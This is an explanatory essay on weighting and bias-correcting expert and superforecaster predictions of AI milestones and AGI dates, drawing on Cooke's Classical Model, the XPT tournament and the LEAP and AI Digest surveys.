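To reward accuracy, one replaces 1/n with weights that depend on past errors. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026), a study of inflation forecasts, includes a common version in which each weight is proportional to the inverse of the mean squared error (MSE):

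wᵢ = (1/MSEᵢ) / (1/MSE₁ + … + 1/MSEₙ).

In the XPT, for example, the superforecasters' median forecast for the price of green hydrogen was $3 too low and the experts' was $4 too low. Based on that question alone, the superforecasters would get a weight of (1/9) / (1/9 + 1/16), or 64%.

Bias correction changes the forecasts and leaves the weights equal. Suppose a group expects a milestone in T years. Let k be the progress that actually occurred over some past period, divided by the progress the group had forecast for it. The corrected wait is

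T′ = T / k.

If a group forecast a rise of 10 points on a benchmark and the actual rise was 15, its k is 15/10, or 1.5. Dividing its forecast wait of 20 years by 1.5 gives about 13 years.

Whatever the weights, averaging the groups' probabilities is better than averaging their dates. If one group's 90% interval for AGI is 2028–2032 and another's is 2052–2070, averaging the endpoints gives 2040–2051, which excludes every year that either group considered likely. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call this a common and rather severe mistake. In one survey they describe, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The average of the experts' medians was 533, while the median of their combined distributions was close to the correct answer of 200.

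### Cooke's method and its critics

Most of the evidence for weighting experts by performance comes from a method that the mathematician Roger Cooke developed, known as the Classical Model. The experts first answer calibration questions from their own field, to which the analyst knows the answers or soon will. They give a range for each answer, usually their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. The analyst then calculates

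wᵢ ∝ Cᵢ × Iᵢ if Cᵢ is at least α, and wᵢ = 0 otherwise.

C is the expert's statistical accuracy, a p-value that gives roughly the chance that someone whose stated probabilities were correct would do at least as badly as this expert did. I measures how narrow the expert's ranges are. The analyst chooses the cutoff α that gives the combined forecast its best score, which often leaves one or two experts with most of the weight.

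*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional studies, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 calibration questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies when the same questions were used to set and test the weights. This is weak evidence, because weights fitted to a set of answers should do well on those answers. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) makes the same objection to an earlier result, in which performance weights won in 44 of 45 studies, and adds that the test used the same score that set the weights.

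Colson and Cooke set the weights using 80% of each study's questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Cooke and colleagues later extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42 of them.

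However, the score multiplies accuracy by narrowness, and performance weights scored higher because their ranges were narrower. On the held-out questions, their average statistical accuracy was 0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights. The narrower ranges are worth the lost accuracy for an engineer who needs a usable estimate. Someone planning for AGI may care more about not ruling out early or late dates, so the wider forecast from equal weights could be more useful to her.

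The gain in point forecasts is also modest. Over 570 questions, the error from averaging the experts' medians was typically 1.65 times the error from performance weighting. But it was also 1.46 times the error from combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights, so most of the improvement came from using full distributions. The performance weights account for the remaining factor of 1.13 (1.65/1.46). Even that may be too high, since Cooke and colleagues seem to have set and tested the weights on the same questions.

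The critics' own tests were less favourable. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method performs on new questions and whether it rewards experts for reporting their beliefs honestly on each question. As Colson and Cooke recount, he left out one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which isn't statistically significant. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, but not when they expanded the set to 40.

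Cooke replied that leaving out one question at a time is biased against his method, and illustrated this with a coin. One expert gives heads an 80% chance and another gives it 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, their forecasts fit the data equally well, so they get equal weights. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining tosses are four times as likely under the first expert's forecast, so that expert gets 80% of the weight. The combined forecast then gives the missing toss a 68% chance of heads, although it was a tail. Removing a head instead produces the opposite mistake.

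The reply seems right about the test. It also shows that such weights are unstable when based on little evidence, since a single toss moved them from 50% to 80%. In the 33 studies, the weights stabilized only when based on about 70% of the calibration questions.

Outside Cooke's method, the results are mixed. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* treats equal weights as a benchmark that is hard to beat in practice, and *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) cites evidence that equal weights do about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. *Chimeric forecasting* (2022) combined human and computer forecasts of disease in the United States. For deaths, performance weights improved the computer forecasts and worsened the human ones under one method of filling in missing forecasts, but did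 the opposite under another.

Equal weights do worse when some forecasters are bad. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models and found that simple averaging was competitive when every model was strong, but fragile when the panel included unreliable models. Human panels can also have many weak members. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate.

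These findings support weighting individuals much more than they support weighting groups. Cooke and colleagues randomly reshuffled answers among the members of each panel and found that luck could not explain how much the real members differed. In the earlier 33 studies, the best expert's p-value was typically several hundred thousand times the worst expert's. The XPT's most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, so there is much less to gain from weighting them differently. A forecaster using past scores would probably gain more by finding the best people within each group than by choosing between the groups.

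### What the XPT's AI results would imply

Bayes' rule offers another way to turn a record into weights. One starts with a prior weight for each group and multiplies it by the probability that the group gave to what happened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports four such probabilities for AI in the XPT. For MATH, MMLU, QuALITY and the Olympiad in turn, the experts' divided by the superforecasters' are

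(21.4/9.3) × (25.0/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) × (8.6/2.3) ≈ 65.

If the four results are independent, the evidence favours the experts by 65 to 1. If the groups start with equal weights, the experts end up with 65/66 of the total weight, or about 98%.

At the other extreme, the four results could be a single observation about how fast language models improved. The fourth root of 65 then gives a ratio of 2.8 to 1 and a weight of 74%. Between the extremes, the ratio depends on the effective sample size. With a correlation of 0.7, the four questions are equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones, which gives a ratio of 3.8 to 1.

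Even the 74% figure depends on treating the published figures as likelihoods. That is fine for the Olympiad, which was a yes/no event. For the benchmarks, the published figures may be the probability of scoring at least as high as the models did, whereas a likelihood is the probability of that particular score. If both groups' forecasts were bell curves of the same width, a rough conversion lowers the ratio for MATH from 2.3 to 1.8 and the product for all four results from 65 to 21.

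| Assumption | Ratio for the experts | Experts' weight |
|---|---|---|
| Four independent AI results | 65 | 98% |
| Correlation of 0.7 | 3.8 | 79% |
| One observation | 2.8 | 74% |
| One observation, figures converted | 2.1 | 68% |
| All 38 questions, with the groups tied | about 1 | about 50% |

The last row shows how much the result depends on the choice of questions. The institute has not published a likelihood ratio for all 38, but a tie in accuracy suggests one near 1. If the superforecasters had given the outcome 13% more probability than the experts did on each of the other 34 questions, the experts' 65 to 1 lead would disappear, since 1.13³⁴ is about 64.

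These four surprising results favour whichever group was more optimistic, so they are a limited guide to weighting the groups, even though it seems reasonable to prefer AI questions when the forecast is about AI. AGI also depends on costs and on how well AI does real jobs, and four test results provide little evidence about either.

The starting weights also matter. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of ways to combine forecasts, notes that the results of Bayesian methods depend on the choice of prior and likelihood. A reader who began with 80% of the weight on the superforecasters would still have 58% on them after a ratio of 2.8 to 1 against them.

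For AGI dates, though, the weighting of these two groups hardly matters at present. In LEAP's spring 2026 survey, the experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047. Going from equal weights to 98% on the experts would make the average of the two medians less than a year and a half later, even though the experts earned the extra weight by expecting faster progress. A weighted average always falls between the groups' dates, so if both dates are too late, the average will be too late as well.

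### Correcting a date for past bias

Correcting for bias can produce a forecast outside that range. Suppose that at the start of 2027, experts expect a milestone in 20 years and superforecasters expect it in 24. Suppose also that over the past few years, progress was 1.5 times what the experts forecast and twice what the superforecasters forecast. All the numbers in this example are invented, and it averages the dates only to keep the arithmetic short.

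Weighting the experts' 20 years and the superforecasters' 24 years equally gives 22 years, or 2049. Putting 74% of the weight on the experts gives 21 years, or 2048. Correcting for bias shortens the experts' forecast to 20/1.5 = 13.3 years and the superforecasters' to 24/2 = 12 years, for an average of 12.7 years. That puts the milestone in 2039, about nine years earlier than either uncorrected average.

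The correction also reverses the order of the groups. The superforecasters made the larger error, so their date shifts more and becomes the earlier one. This could be right if they misjudged only the speed of progress. But dividing by two is a mistake if they chose a late date because they think the milestone requires more than benchmarks measure.

The formula assumes that k stays the same for the whole period. The experts' original 20-year wait can be counted as 20 units of progress at one unit a year. At the recent pace of 1.5 units a year, the first five years cover 7.5 units and leave 12.5. The date then depends on the pace after 2031.

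| Pace after five years, in units a year | Total wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (speeds up) | 10 years | 2037 |
| 1.5 (stays the same) | 13.3 years | 2040 |
| 1 (falls to the forecast pace) | 17.5 years | 2044 |
| 0.5 (slows sharply) | 30 years | 2057 |

In the last case, the experts' uncorrected date of 2047 would be too early, even though they had underestimated progress for years. A careful forecaster would give each path a probability and combine the results, which produces a much wider range than a single corrected date.

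The value of k is also hard to estimate, and the most recent surprise can dominate the estimate. In 2021 the Hypermind crowd expected the MATH record to rise from about 7% to 12.7% by June 2022. It reached 50.3%, so k was (50.3 − 7) / (12.7 − 7), or 7.6. Multiplying the crowd's next forecast, a rise of 13.8 points, by 7.6 would have given a rise of 105 points and a score of 155%. The record actually rose by 19.3 points, so k was 1.4.

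Working in log-odds easily avoids impossible scores, but a more serious problem is that forecasters learn. The crowd had already raised its forecast after Minerva, so correcting it for the earlier miss would have counted the same news twice. Before correcting a group's forecast, one should check whether its members have changed their views since the miss.

Forecasts by one group in one year can imply very different corrections. AI Digest's respondents forecast that the SWE-bench Verified record would rise from 55% to 88% in 2025, and it reached 80.9%, for a k of 0.78. They also forecast that the revenue of three AI companies would rise from $4.7 billion to $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion, for a k of 2.3. A 20-year wait would become more than 25 years if corrected by the software result and less than nine if corrected by the revenue result.

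A sensible compromise is to apply a partial correction by raising k to a power between 0 and 1, with a higher power when the misses come from several years and several kinds of question. At a power of one half, the experts' k falls from 1.5 to 1.22 and their date becomes 2043. Choosing the power is a judgment, as is applying the full correction or none.

### Which groups should get more weight

The best argument for keeping the superforecasters' weight is that they have assigned probabilities skillfully on many more questions than there are about AI. They also have less at stake in the field, which may matter because the XPT's experts expected more of both AI and climate technology than the superforecasters did. When planning the tournament, Karger and colleagues expected people chosen for forecasting skill, with some attention to diversity of views, to forecast more accurately than people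 chosen mainly for diversity.

But superforecasters' skill may not extend to AI. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) summarizes the research as finding that superforecasting ability in one field doesn't necessarily transfer to another, and that subject experts are often poor forecasters in their own area. So neither a record of forecasting elections nor a record of publishing machine-learning research is enough to justify giving a group a large weight.

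Experts and people who follow AI closely have made smaller errors on benchmarks, partly because they hear about results sooner. Hearing about Minerva early helped in forecasting the next year's MATH score, but it would barely help in forecasting 2047. If the smaller errors came from a better understanding of why models improve, these groups' long-range forecasts would deserve more weight too. The record so far doesn't show how much of their advantage came from earlier news and how much, if any, came from better understanding.

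Close followers are the hardest group to weight because they rarely answered the same questions as the others at the same time. For the highest FrontierMath score at the end of 2025, AI Digest's median forecast was 0.7 points too low, while most LEAP panellists were at least 8.7 points too low. AI Digest's median was so accurate partly because errors in forecasts made before and after the o3 announcement happened to cancel out, yet weighting by inverse squared error would give its respondents more than 99% of the weight.

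With so little evidence, equal weights are a reasonable starting point. The XPT's AI results justify raising the experts' weight to perhaps 60% or 70%, with the rest on the superforecasters. Adding close followers to the average will usually change an AGI date much more than that shift, because their dates are often decades earlier. Their weight should depend mostly on whether one accepts their reasons for thinking that progress on benchmarks and coding leads quickly to AGI.
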